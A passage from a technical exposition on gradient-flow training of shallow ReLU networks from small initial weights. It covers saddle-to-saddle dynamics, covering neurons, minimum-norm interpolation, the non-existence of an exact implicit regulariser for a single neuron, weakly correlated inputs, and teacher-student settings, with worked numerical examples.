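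Starting from q = α², the neuron takes about (n/Y_j) log(1/α) to reach order-one size, which is about 13.8 n/Y_j for α = 10^−6. Growing from 10% to 90% of its final squared length takes only (n/Y_j) ln 9, or about 2.2 n/Y_j. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly, and the flat period becomes longer relative to the drop as α shrinks. A neuron that covers more points, or points with larger labels, has a larger Y_j and reaches order-one size sooner.

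### Four phases when some neurons cover every point

Let Y_+ be the square root of the sum of the squared positive labels, and Y_− the same quantity for the negative labels. We assume that Y_+ is larger. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion assume that at least one neuron with positive output weight starts active on all inputs with positive labels, and at least one with negative output weight starts active on all inputs with negative labels. We call these the covering neurons. Under these assumptions, training has four phases.

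The first phase lasts a small fraction of (n/Y_−) log(1/α), and all neurons remain tiny throughout. During this phase, the covering neurons turn toward D_+ or −D_−, where D_+ and D_− are the sums of y_i x_i/n over the examples with positive and negative labels, respectively.

The positive covering neurons have the highest growth rate, Y_+/n. In the second phase they grow until they fit all the positive labels, at a time of about (n/Y_+) log(1/α). Any other neuron with positive output weight covers only some of the positive labels, so it grows more slowly and is still tiny when the positive residuals vanish, after which nothing drives its growth.

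Training then stalls because the gradient is almost zero. The large neurons have no residuals left to reduce, and the small ones are too small to respond much. The loss is still well above zero, and it would fall if the negative covering neurons grew. The network is therefore near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction. The origin, where training began, is another saddle point. Researchers use the term saddle-to-saddle dynamics for training that repeatedly stalls near one saddle and then moves quickly to the next.

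The third phase begins when the negative covering neurons reach order-one size, at time about (n/Y_−) log(1/α). These neurons then fit the negative labels while the positive neurons hardly move.

By the end of this phase, the weights are close to an interpolator. Near it, the squared length of the gradient is at least Y_−/n times the loss. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to that squared length, so in the fourth phase the loss decays exponentially at a rate of at least Y_−/n. Such an inequality cannot hold throughout training because it fails at every saddle, so the proof must first show that the weights reach a region where it holds. This requires controlling errors that can build up over a time of order log(1/α).

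The resulting theorem states that gradient flow converges to zero loss for every α below a threshold that depends on the data and the width, and that its end point converges to a minimum-norm interpolator as α goes to zero. The trained network computes the same function as a two-neuron network with one neuron along D_+ and one along −D_−, and half its squared norm is Y_+ + Y_−.

No interpolator can do better. In any interpolator, consider the neurons with positive output weight. On an input with a positive label, the other neurons can only lower the output, so the positive-weight neurons must together contribute at least y_i. Project each of their weight vectors w_j onto the span of the positive-label inputs on which that neuron is active, and add up these projections weighted by a_j. The sum has an inner product of at least y_i with each positive-label input, so its length is at least Y_+.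 By the triangle inequality, the total strength Σ a_j ‖w_j‖ of these neurons is at least the length of the sum. The same argument shows that the neurons with negative output weight have total strength at least Y_−.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion showed the phases in an experiment that trained a 60-neuron network on two points, x = −0.5 with label −1 and x = 2 with label 1. Adding the constant coordinate makes the inputs (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1), which are orthogonal but not unit length. The network left its first saddle after about 5,000 iterations and its second after about 11,000. The theoretical growth rates differ by a factor of 2, close to the ratio of these escape times.

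The minimum-norm function for this dataset is max(0, 0.4x + 0.2) − max(0, 0.8 − 0.4x). It has a kink at each of the two data points, with slope 0.8 between them and 0.4 outside. Its variation norm is 1.34, compared with 2 for the straight line through the same points, although some researchers had conjectured that a network would learn a line whenever one fits.

The authors roughly estimate that the threshold on α shrinks exponentially in the number of samples and like 1/√m in the width. With larger α, their networks still seemed to reach a minimum-norm interpolator, but without a plateau between fitting the positive labels and fitting the negative ones. The plateaus therefore seem to need a smaller α than the bias toward small norm does.

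### The width that covering neurons require

The covering condition sets no explicit minimum width, and a network with two suitable neurons satisfies it, but it is very hard to satisfy with random starting weights. A neuron has a positive output weight with probability one half and is active on all n_+ positive-label inputs with probability 2^(−n_+). With 20 positive labels, about one neuron in two million meets both requirements.

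The condition is also necessary for reaching the minimum norm. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability of success. If the starting directions are uniformly random, a network of width m ends at a global minimum of the squared loss plus a small weight penalty with probability at most m 2^(−n*), where n* is the number of positive or negative labels, whichever is larger. For 64 points with evenly split labels and a thousand neurons, this bound is about one in 4.3 million.

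The proof relies mainly on the equation for w_j·x_i. The weight penalty adds a term that shrinks w_j·x_i toward zero without changing its sign, so a neuron that starts inactive on x_i still never becomes active on it. Every global minimum must contain a neuron active on all the positive-label inputs and one active on all the negative-label inputs. If no neuron has such a pattern at the start, none will have it at the end. The argument does not depend on the initialisation scale, so larger starting weights do not help, and it also applies to the minimum-norm interpolator when there is no penalty.

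Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues also examined the landscape of the penalised loss by drawing random assignments of activation patterns to the neurons and computing the best network that keeps each assignment's patterns. For orthogonal inputs, almost every assignment contained a spurious stationary point at widths far below 2^n. For Gaussian inputs with labels from a small ReLU network, few assignments contained a global minimum at small widths either, but at most roughly one in ten contained a spurious stationary point. Orthogonal data may therefore be close to a worst case for reaching the exact minimum.

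Training can miss the exact minimum and still come close to it. Four years before a proof appeared, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion guessed that at ordinary widths the loss would still go to zero, but training would pass through more saddles, and the final function would have more kinks and a larger norm.

### An algorithm that predicts the order of events

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that uses the data and the starting weights to compute the whole course of training in the limit of small α, without training the network.

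It measures time in units of log(1/α), because every wait near a saddle is proportional to log(1/α). It measures the size of neuron j by a growth exponent

ℓ_j = log ‖w_j‖ / log(1/α).

A neuron of length α has exponent −1, one of length √α has exponent −1/2, and one of order-one length has exponent 0. An aligned neuron's exponent rises linearly in these units, with slope ‖D_j‖. The procedure is as follows.

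1. For each neuron, find S_j from the starting weights. Set every exponent to −1, and mark all neurons as dormant and all data points as unfitted.
2. For each dormant neuron, compute D_j from the points in S_j that are still unfitted. The length of D_j is the square root of the sum of their squared labels, divided by n.
3. Compute each dormant neuron's remaining wait, −ℓ_j/‖D_j‖. The neuron with the shortest wait activates next.
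4. Move the clock forward by that wait. This is the jump time.
5. Raise the exponent of every other dormant neuron by the wait times its own ‖D_j‖.
6. Give the activated neuron its final value. It lies along D_j (or −D_j), and its squared length is n‖D_j‖, which is exactly what it needs to fit its remaining points.
7. Remove that neuron from the dormant list and all points in its S_j from the unfitted list. Return to step 2.

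The procedure stops when no dormant neuron has an unfitted point in its set. The loss is then zero if every point belongs to at least one S_j. Otherwise, the points that belong to no S_j are never fitted.

When another neuron activates, a dormant neuron keeps the growth it has accumulated, but it then grows more slowly if the two share data points. The order of activation can therefore differ from the order of the initial growth rates. A neuron that began more slowly may overtake one with a higher initial rate if an earlier neuron has already fit most of the faster neuron's points.

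### Three labels worked through

For three orthonormal inputs with labels 3, 4 and 12, and neurons with positive output weights, the result depends on which inputs the neurons are active on at the start.

Suppose some neuron is active on all three points. Its D_j has length √(9 + 16 + 144)/3 = 13/3, so it activates at time 3/13 ≈ 0.23 and fits all three points in one jump. Half the squared norm of the trained network is 13, the minimum. The result is the same whatever other neurons are present, because no other set of points gives a longer D_j.

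Now suppose there are only two neurons, with A active on points 1 and 2 and B active on points 2 and 3. A grows at rate 5/3 and B at rate √160/3 ≈ 4.22. B activates first, at time 1/4.22 ≈ 0.24, and fits the labels 4 and 12. By then A's exponent has risen from −1 to −0.605. Point 2 drops out of A's set, so A turns toward x₁ and its rate falls to 3/3 = 1. A activates 0.605 units of time later, at about 0.84, and fits the label 3. Half the squared norm is then √160 + 3 ≈ 15.65.

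With one neuron for each point, the neurons activate in order of label size, and half the squared norm equals the sum of the labels.

| Points covered by the neurons | Jump times, in units of log(1/α) | Half the squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.23 | 13 |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | 0.24, 0.84 | 15.65 |
| {1}, {2} and {3} | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 19 |

All three networks fit the labels exactly, but their outputs differ on other inputs. On x₁ − x₂, the network with a single covering neuron outputs 0 and the other two output 3.

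The network with neurons A and B also shows why a proof is difficult. When B activates, A is still active on point 2. With α = 10^−6, A's component along x₂ is then about 0.0002, and nothing removes it when B fits the point. As A grows to its final size, this component would add about 0.0003 to the output at point 2, where the label is 4. The error vanishes as α goes to zero, but a proof has to show that such errors don't grow and that A doesn't turn back toward points already fitted.

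### The theorem and its range of widths

Town and colleagues prove that as α goes to zero, the path of gradient flow, in rescaled time, converges to the path that the procedure predicts. The convergence is uniform over any closed interval of times that contains no jump. The theorem assumes orthonormal inputs, exactly balanced starting weights, and a ReLU derivative of 0 at 0. It also needs these conditions on the draw of the weights and labels:

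- Every data point belongs to at least one S_j.
- No S_j is empty, and no two are equal.
- No label is zero, and the next neuron to activate is never a tie.

The proof goes from one saddle to the next by induction. Between jumps, the dormant neurons keep their directions and grow exponentially. Around a jump, one neuron grows to full size so fast in rescaled time that the others hardly grow. Just afterwards, the remaining dormant neurons turn to their new directions, which also takes no rescaled time in the limit.

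For random weights, the conditions on the sets hold with probability at least

1 − n (3/4)^m − ½ m(m + 3) (1/2)^(n̄ + 1),

where n̄ is the smaller of the numbers of positive and negative labels. The first subtracted term bounds the chance that some point has no neuron. A given neuron covers a given point with probability 1/4, since it must have the right output sign and start active there. For 64 evenly split labels and 40 neurons, the whole expression is above 99.9%. The necessary width grows only like log n: even for a million points, the first term drops below 1 at 49 neurons. Dana, Bach and Pillaud-Vivien had proved in 2025 that a width of this order is enough for convergence to zero loss, and the new theorem recovers their result on orthogonal data.

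The second subtracted term bounds the chance that some neuron's set is empty or that two neurons have the same set. Town and colleagues give the upper end of their range for m as far below 2^(n/2), but when the labels split evenly, their explicit formula is stricter and becomes uninformative at around m = 2^(n/4). Only the proof seems to need this upper limit. Neurons with the same set align and grow together, so one could treat each such group as a single neuron, and Town and colleagues expect the theorem to extend this way.

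The theorem does not specify how small α must be. If two jump times are close together, the second neuron starts to affect the output before the first has finished growing, unless α is extremely small. A wide network has many neurons with similar growth rates, so close jump times should be common.

### How far the norm is from the minimum

Covering neurons are too rare at these widths, so the trained network will not have the minimum norm. Town and colleagues prove that half its squared norm is nevertheless at most

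5 (√n_+ + √n_−) max |y_i|

with high probability, where n_+ and n_− are the numbers of positive and negative labels. If all labels are 1 or −1, the minimum is √n_+ + √n_−, so the trained network is within a factor of five of it. One neuron per point would give n. For 10,000 evenly split labels of size 1, the minimum is about 141, five times that is 707, and one neuron per point gives 10,000. When a few labels are much larger than the rest, the comparison is weaker, because the bound depends on the largest label.

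The square root arises because each new neuron fits about half of the remaining points. Suppose n_+ labels equal 1 and each neuron fits exactly half of the points that remain. The first neuron then contributes √(n_+/2), the second contributes √(n_+/4), and so on. These contributions form a geometric series that sums to (1 + √2)√n_+, about 2.4 times the minimum. After about log₂ n_+ neurons, almost no points remain to fit.

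The same halving also makes the network sparse. After early alignment, a thousand neurons may point in a thousand directions, but the first ten or so of each sign to grow can fit nearly a thousand points of that sign. The rest have no points left to fit, so they stay tiny. The effective width is then of order log n, compared with 2 for a network that has covering neurons of both signs.

The theorem gives a weak quantitative guarantee for datasets of realistic size. It assumes that log m is much smaller than n̄^(1/8)/log n̄, and its failure probability shrinks only like exp(−c n̄^(1/8)) for some constant c. At n̄ = 5,000, the eighth root is 2.9. The proof also does not use the order in which neurons activate and instead covers every possible choice of the first log n of them, so it cannot show that the norm falls as the width grows.

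Experiments suggest that the squared norm does grow like the square root of the number of points, and that it declines with width when training starts from small weights. Town and colleagues trained networks on n orthonormal points with Gaussian labels, using a width that grew like log n. As n increased, the squared norm grew like √n and stayed within a constant factor of the minimum. They then varied the width with the number of points fixed at 32. When training started from tiny balanced weights, the squared norm approached the minimum as the network grew wider, but it kept increasing with width when training started from PyTorch's default initial weights, which are much larger.

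### Six neurons and 64 points

In their main experiment, Town and colleagues tested the predicted jump times. They trained six neurons on 64 orthonormal points in 64 dimensions. The labels were absolute values of Gaussian random numbers, so all were positive, and all output weights started positive. With labels of both signs, the loss curve would have mixed two separate processes, because each neuron ends up orthogonal to all inputs whose labels have the opposite sign to its output weight.

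Six neurons is close to the smallest workable width. The chance that no neuron starts active on a given point is 1/64, so six randomly drawn neurons cover all 64 points only about 37% of the time.

The neurons started with length e^(−500), or about 10^(−217). Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot multiply numbers that small, so the simulation stored a rescaled copy of the weights and tracked the logarithm of the scale separately. The first jump came after roughly 507,000 passes through the data. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped at the times the procedure had predicted. At each drop, the network fitted another group of points.

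On a logarithmic scale, the neurons' lengths followed straight segments whose slopes decreased at the jumps. A neuron's growth slowed exactly when another neuron had fitted points that the two shared. Just after the first jump, the dormant neurons quickly turned to the new directions that the procedure gives.

The agreement is close, but the starting weights are far smaller than any used in practice. The experiment confirms the limiting description but does not show how accurate it is at, for example, α = 10^−3.

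### A general recipe with fewer proofs

Much of this procedure also makes sense for other data and networks. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) had proposed a general version the year before, in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, for any network that is a sum of neurons and whose activation is 0 at 0. At each stage, some neurons are dormant and the others are active. Their version alternates between two steps.

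In the first step, the active neurons stay fixed. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, which is the average product of its output and the current residual. For a ReLU neuron, the utility is the landscape G from early alignment, with the labels replaced by the residuals, multiplied by the sign of the output weight. The utility also determines how fast the neuron grows, so its integral over time determines which neuron reaches order-one size first, and when.

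In the second step, that neuron joins the active ones, and they adjust together until the loss stops falling. The new residuals then define new utilities for the neurons that are still dormant.

Orthogonal inputs make the second step much simpler, because only the new neuron has to move. For general inputs, the earlier neurons move too, and one of them can shrink back to zero and become dormant again.

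Kunin and colleagues prove that their recipe matches gradient flow in the limit of small α for diagonal linear networks, but a general proof remains open. Diagonal linear networks are linear regressions in which each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights. Their coefficients become non-zero one at a time, and a coefficient must return to zero before it can change sign.

The recipe's other successes combine calculation with experiment. In fully connected linear networks, it leads to the conjecture that training adds one rank at a time, and simulations agree well. It has also been applied to networks with squared activations that learn addition modulo p, where each number is represented by a cyclic shift of a fixed pattern. In one run with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the pattern was a sum of three waves whose Fourier coefficients had sizes 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the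 waves in order from strongest to weakest. None of the settings worked out in detail uses the ReLU, so for ReLU networks the recipe's main support is the later theorem on orthogonal inputs.

Real loss curves often show no visible steps. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small jumps. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) shows that this can happen in linear networks. It lets the input, hidden and output dimensions grow in proportion, so the number of things to learn also grows. In this limit, the jumps merge into a continuous process that learns the strongest components of the data first and the weaker ones gradually.

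Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study the same process in deeper networks. They consider saddle points where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. If gradient flow starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights stay small but converge in direction. This extends their earlier result on later saddles, which required the small neurons to contribute separately to the output. That requirement fails in deep networks because the small neurons also feed into one another.

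The theorem covers the time training spends near a saddle, but not the path to the next one. In experiments, neurons that stayed negligible near one saddle were still negligible when gradient descent approached the next. Their earlier theorem does cover the path from the origin to the first saddle. For layered networks, however, the part showing that negligible neurons stay negligible applies to linear activations and to squares and higher powers of the ReLU, but not to the ReLU itself.

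Kumar and Haupt turned these observations into a training method called neuron pursuit. It starts with one neuron in each layer and trains this small network by gradient descent. It then adds a neuron, using the saddle analysis to choose its layer and starting weights, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. The method adds neurons gradually by design, as does the idealised process that Maennel and colleagues simulated on MNIST. On orthogonal inputs, by contrast, gradient flow produces this gradual order in a network that has all its neurons from the start.

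## Regression when the inputs are correlated

On orthogonal inputs, gradient flow from tiny weights reaches an interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights if the network has covering neurons. The proof fails for correlated inputs because a neuron that has switched off on an input can switch on again. For some correlated datasets, the result is false even for a single neuron, and no other function of the weights can replace the sum of squares. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, however, training still reaches zero loss, and for one or two neurons there is a formula for the solution.

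### No function of the weights predicts the solution

In linear regression, gradient flow from w = 0 only adds multiples of the inputs to w, so w remains a linear combination of them. Exactly one interpolator is such a combination, and it has the smallest norm. Training therefore reaches the interpolator that minimizes R(w) = ‖w‖, whatever the data.

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, considered training a single ReLU neuron, h(x) = max(0, w·x), with gradient flow. They asked whether there is a function R of the weights such that, whenever training converges to zero loss, its end point minimises R among all weights with zero loss. R can be any function that does not depend on the data. If it could depend on the data, the question would be trivial, because R could be 0 at the point that training reaches and 1 everywhere else.

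They proved that any such R is constant except possibly at w = 0, so it predicts nothing. The proof starts from three data points, where γ ≥ 0 is a number they vary:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The labels 16 and 18 force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The label 0 only requires γ(w₂ + w₃) ≤ 0, so for positive γ, w₃ can be any number up to 1. The solution with the smallest norm has w₃ = 0.

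Training starts at w = 0, with the ReLU's derivative at 0 set to 1 (if it were 0, the weights would never move). At first, w moves in the direction of the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, (120, 20, 0), so w₂ rises, although it has to end at −1. While w₂ + w₃ is positive, the neuron's output on the last input is too high, so the flow subtracts a multiple of (0, γ, γ) from w, which makes w₃ negative. As w₂ then falls, the neuron becomes inactive on the last input, and w₃ stops changing because the other inputs are zero in that coordinate. It ends at 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

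For both γ = 0 and γ = 1, every point (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 has zero loss. Training ends at s = 0 in one case and at s ≈ −0.04 in the other, so both endpoints must minimize R over these points. Rotating the inputs rotates the training path, and scaling the labels scales it. R must therefore have the same value at w and w + v for any non-zero w and any v perpendicular to w with length about 0.008‖w‖.

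Two vectors of equal length at a small angle to each other can reach a common point by such steps, so R is constant on every sphere around the origin. Each step also lengthens the vector slightly, so repeated steps reach arbitrarily large spheres on which R has the same value. R never falls below its starting value along the direction of a step, so on any sphere in between, R is at least its value on a smaller sphere and at most its value on a larger one. R therefore has the same value on all of these spheres.

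The result also holds in more than three dimensions, since one can add zero coordinates to the inputs. For a neuron with a trained output weight, a max(0, w·x), Vardi and Shamir reach a similar conclusion: R can express only balancedness, |a| = ‖w‖. This version assumes that for γ = 5 the third coordinate of aw stays negative as the initial output weight goes to zero. They checked this assumption only by experiment, running gradient descent with initial output weights from 1 down to 10^−5, and the results supported it.

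A function R that worked for shallow ReLU networks in general would also have to work for networks with one hidden neuron, so neither small norm nor sparsity can be the exact rule for all datasets. The theorem on orthogonal inputs is consistent with this because it covers only a restricted class of data.

### The norm is at most twice the minimum

The minimum-norm rule does hold approximately for one neuron. Let w* be the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm, and write σ for the activation. Along the flow,

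d/dt ½‖w − w*‖² = −Σ_i (σ(w·x_i) − σ(w*·x_i)) σ'(w·x_i) (w·x_i − w*·x_i).

Since σ never decreases, the two differences in each term cannot have opposite signs and σ' is never negative, so the distance to w* never grows. If training starts at zero, that distance is at most ‖w*‖ at the end, so the final norm is at most 2‖w*‖ by the triangle inequality.

The bound assumes that training reaches zero loss. In the three-point example, the final norm is much closer to the minimum than the bound requires. For γ = 5, it is about 5.103, less than 0.1% above the minimum of 5.099. The example rules out an exact rule but gives little information about how inaccurate an approximate one would be. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for approximate rules, or for functions R that depend on the data in some simple way.

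The argument does not extend directly to networks with several neurons. The residual then depends on the whole network's output, so its sign need not match the sign of w·x_i − w*·x_i for any particular neuron.

### Why leaky ReLU behaves differently

For a single neuron with a strictly increasing activation, such as leaky ReLU, zero loss requires w·x_i = σ^(−1)(y_i) for every i. The zero-loss solutions therefore satisfy a set of linear equations, as in linear regression. The flow still changes w only by linear combinations of the inputs, so if it reaches zero loss, it again ends exactly at the solution closest to its starting point. In the three-point example with γ > 0, the label 0 would force w₂ + w₃ = 0, and the only solution would be (5, −1, 1).

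With ReLU, any w with w·x_i ≤ 0 fits a label of 0. Once the neuron is inactive on x_i, that input no longer constrains w, but the multiple of x_i that the flow has already added or subtracted stays in w. A minimum-norm solution would not contain this multiple.

### Weakly correlated inputs still allow zero loss

Zero loss is an assumption in the results above, and for correlated inputs it is not guaranteed. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, prove it for networks with both layers trained, provided the correlations are weak enough. Let G be the matrix of inner products x_i·x_k, with its diagonal set to zero, and let ‖G‖ be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Their condition is

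‖G‖ < (min ‖x_i‖² / √n) · (min |y_i| / max |y_i|).

For 100 inputs of length 1 with labels 1 and −1, the right-hand side is 0.1. If every pair had the same positive inner product, it would have to be below about 0.001. Random inputs are easier to handle because their inner products vary in sign and partly cancel. Their ‖G‖/‖x‖² is of order √(n/d), so a dimension d of order n² is enough.

Every neuron must also start with |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖, which keeps the sign of its output weight fixed. A network of width at least 4 ln(n/ε) then reaches zero loss with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 points and at most a 1% chance of failure, 47 neurons are enough. The loss decays exponentially, at a long-run average rate of at least C/n, where C depends on the sizes of the inputs and labels.

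As with orthogonal inputs, every data point needs at least one neuron that starts active on it and has the right output sign. The new step is to show that some neuron with the right output sign is always active on the point during training. Suppose the largest w_j·x_i among these neurons approaches zero. The network's output at x_i then cannot be both of the right sign and far from zero, so the residual at x_i is at least about as large as the label and increases this largest value. The other data points can decrease it, but their residuals are limited because the total loss never increases. The condition on ‖G‖ ensures that the increase due to x_i is larger than the decrease due to the other points.

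Each point therefore always has an active neuron, and the squared gradient stays above a positive multiple of the loss. That multiple depends on the smallest a_j² − ‖w_j‖², which balancedness keeps constant. If the starting weights have size α, this difference is of order α², so long plateaus are still possible early in training.

Without the condition on the output weights, the network can fail to fit the data. Dana and colleagues give an example with two orthogonal inputs, labels of opposite sign, and two neurons that start active on both inputs but have very small output weights. The input with the larger label gives both output weights the same sign as its label. Both neurons then switch off on the other input, so the network never fits it.

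The dimension requirement seems much stronger than necessary. In an experiment with random inputs in 100 dimensions and 38 or 39 neurons, training almost always reached zero loss with up to about 2,900 points and almost never did with 3,100 or more. Requiring the dimension to be of order n² would allow only about ten points here, up to constants. At a fixed width, the largest number of points the network could fit grew in proportion to the dimension. A proof for n proportional to d would need a new method, because ‖G‖ is then too large for the argument above.

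For exactly orthogonal inputs and a fixed width, they also show that the rate of decay is eventually at most of order 1/√n. They conjecture that this is the typical order, and results from networks trained on 1,000 to 2,000 points in 2,000 dimensions were consistent with this conjecture.

The theorem holds for every initialisation scale, including scales so large that the neurons barely change direction. Training runs at different scales can end at very different functions, so the theorem does not identify the interpolator that training reaches.

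### Tracking each example with two numbers

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, identify the solution for networks with one or two neurons. They fix each output weight at 1 or −1 and train only the hidden weights, using gradient descent with finite steps. The inputs are random with mean zero. The labels can be any numbers whose absolute values lie between y_min and y_max.

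Take one neuron with output weight 1. It cannot produce negative outputs, so the best it can do is fit the positive labels and output zero on the inputs with negative labels. If w starts as a combination of the inputs, it remains one, and two numbers describe each example:

- The primal variable z_i = w·x_i is the neuron's value on the input before the ReLU.
- The dual variable c_i is the coefficient of x_i in w = Σ_i c_i x_i.

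The two are related by z_i = ‖x_i‖² c_i + Σ_{k≠i} (x_i·x_k) c_k. A gradient step of size η adds η(y_i − z_i) to c_i if z_i is positive and leaves c_i unchanged otherwise. Example i therefore affects the weights only when z_i is positive, and c_i measures its effect so far.

Let λ be the list of eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix (not the weight decay), and let ‖λ‖₁ be their sum, which is the average squared length of an input. In high dimension, each input's squared length is close to ‖λ‖₁, and the inner products between different inputs are comparatively small. Thus z_i is approximately ‖λ‖₁ c_i, and each z_i depends mostly on its own example.

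### The activation pattern settles after one step

Suppose the neuron starts with a tiny positive z_i on every example, and let η = 1/(2‖λ‖₁). After one step, c_i is about ηy_i and z_i is about y_i/2. The neuron stays active on examples with label 1, where z_i ≈ 0.5, and is off on examples with label −1, where z_i ≈ −0.5.

On an active example with a positive label, each further step moves z_i about halfway toward the label, so the step cannot make z_i negative. On an inactive example, c_i no longer changes. The other examples can still disturb z_i through the inner products. Relative to ‖λ‖₁, their combined disturbance is at most of order √(n/d) times the Euclidean norm of the residual vector. That norm is at most of order √n y_max, so the disturbance is at most of order n y_max/√d. Keeping this bound below y_min requires d to be at least of order n²(y_max/y_min)².

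Lai and colleagues prove that under this condition the activation pattern stays fixed from the first step onward, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−cn) for some constant c. Their proof adapts the argument of Dana and colleagues to handle active examples and uses a new argument for inactive ones.

This condition uses an effective dimension. If the labels have similar sizes, the theorem requires ‖λ‖₁²/‖λ‖₂² to be at least of order n², and ‖λ‖₁ divided by the largest eigenvalue to be at least of order n^1.5. Both ratios equal d when the inputs vary equally in all directions. If one direction accounts for a tenth of the total variance, the second ratio is at most 10, however many coordinates the inputs have. That is too low even for ten data points, which need a ratio of about 32 if the constants are near 1.

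A version for non-random inputs requires all inner products between distinct inputs to be below a small multiple of 1/n when the inputs have unit norm and the labels have equal size. This is far less strict than the order-α limit in the proof for orthogonal inputs, although that proof covers many neurons and two trained layers.

### Comparing the limit with the minimum norm

Once the activation pattern is fixed, the neuron is doing linear regression on the examples with positive labels. Gradient descent therefore converges to the weights that fit those labels and are closest to w^(1), the weights after the first step.

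The minimum-norm solution w* has the smallest norm among all weights that satisfy w·x_i = y_i for positive labels and w·x_i ≤ 0 for negative ones. Lai and colleagues show that w* is also the minimum-norm linear fit to all the positive examples and some of the negative ones, with each negative label replaced by zero. The included negative examples are those whose constraint w·x_i ≤ 0 prevents a smaller norm. This selection depends on the whole dataset and has no explicit formula. The other negative examples have a coefficient of zero in w*.

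Gradient descent does not select such a subset. Every negative example keeps the coefficient c_i ≈ ηy_i from the first step, which is the same kind of leftover as w₃ in the three-point example. Each leftover adds a vector of length about η|y_i|√‖λ‖₁ to w. These vectors are nearly orthogonal, so for n₋ negative labels of size 1 their sum has length about

η‖λ‖₁ √(n₋/‖λ‖₁).

The product η‖λ‖₁ is of constant order because the theorem requires a step size within a constant factor of 1/‖λ‖₁. The distance between the gradient descent limit and w* is therefore of order √(n₋/‖λ‖₁), or √(n/‖λ‖₁) if a fixed fraction of the labels is negative. Lai and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this order, and their simulations match these bounds. If all labels are positive, the limit is exactly w*.

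For n = 100 and d = 10,000, with variance 1 in every direction, ‖λ‖₁ is 10,000 and √(n/‖λ‖₁) is 0.1. These values meet the condition d ≥ n², ignoring constants. If half the labels are 1 and half are −1, and η = 1/(2‖λ‖₁), the estimate above gives a distance of about 0.035.

Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close, which is true in absolute terms but not relative to the size of the solutions. Fitting 50 labels of size 1 takes a w* with a norm of only about √(50/10,000) ≈ 0.07, and the distance between the solutions is about half of that. This ratio does not shrink as d grows, because both lengths fall like 1/√d. The norm of the gradient descent solution is about 12% above the minimum. On a new random input, both solutions give outputs that are small compared with the labels.

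Much of the gap seems to come from the finite step size rather than the correlations, because the estimate above would be the same for exactly orthogonal inputs. On such inputs, gradient flow from a tiny initialization would stop each negative example at z_i = 0, leaving almost no gap. The theorem requires a minimum step size, which excludes gradient flow, so it does not show how large the gap would be with correlated inputs and very small steps.

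### Two neurons, and the limits of fixed output weights

With one neuron of each output sign, the network can fit all the labels. If both neurons start small and active on every example, then after one step the positive neuron becomes inactive on all negative examples and the negative neuron on all positive ones. Each neuron then fits the labels of its own sign without affecting the other's fit. The positive neuron ends at a distance of order √(n₋/‖λ‖₁) from its minimum-norm counterpart, and the negative neuron at a distance of order √(n₊/‖λ‖₁), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. At least one of these distances is positive, so the network never reaches the exact minimum-norm solution.

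Starting active on every example is a strong requirement. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, a neuron with a random direction is active on all n of them with probability about 2^(−n), so such neurons are even rarer than covering neurons. Without this requirement, a neuron can fail to fit the data. Suppose two inputs at an obtuse angle both have positive labels, and a single neuron starts active on only one of them. As the neuron grows to fit that input, it can turn further away from the other and never activate on it. Lai and colleagues prove that this happens for suitable starting weights.

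The results have been extended to more neurons only for the case where different neurons start active on separate groups of examples, which a random initialisation does not produce. The case where d is larger than n but not much larger is also open. In simulations of this case, the primal and dual variables interacted in more complicated ways.

Fixing the output weights also removes early alignment and the competition over which neuron grows first. A neuron's weights then change at speed ‖D_j‖ regardless of its size, so even a tiny neuron grows immediately.

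The norm being minimised also changes. With output weights fixed at 1 or −1, splitting a neuron into two parallel halves leaves the function unchanged but halves its contribution to the sum of squared hidden weights. In a wider network, keeping this norm small would favour spreading a function over many neurons, and the norm would no longer correspond to the variation norm.

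## When the labels come from a simple network: does training recover its neurons?

With real data, nobody knows in advance which neurons a network should learn. Theorists therefore generate the labels with a small network they choose, the teacher, and train a second network, the student, on those labels. They can then compare the student's trained neurons with the teacher's. The student is usually wider than the teacher, so some setting of its weights fits every label. But a wide student can often produce the same labels in many other ways, so its neurons can differ from the teacher's even when the fit is perfect.

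### One teacher neuron

The simplest teacher is a single neuron, y = max(0, v*·x), with v* of length 1. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023), in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, assume every training input lies within 45° of v*. All labels are then positive, and so is the inner product of any two inputs. Gradient flow trains both layers of a student network of any width m, starting from balanced weights of scale α. They also require at least one neuron with positive output weight to start active on some input. With random initial weights, this and a minor technical condition hold with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m, which is about 94% for ten neurons.

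The first phase goes as it did for the two inputs 53° apart in the discussion of early alignment. Active neurons with positive output weight align with the sum of all inputs weighted by their labels, and neurons with negative output weight switch off. The remaining active neurons then act as a single neuron, which is enough to match this teacher.

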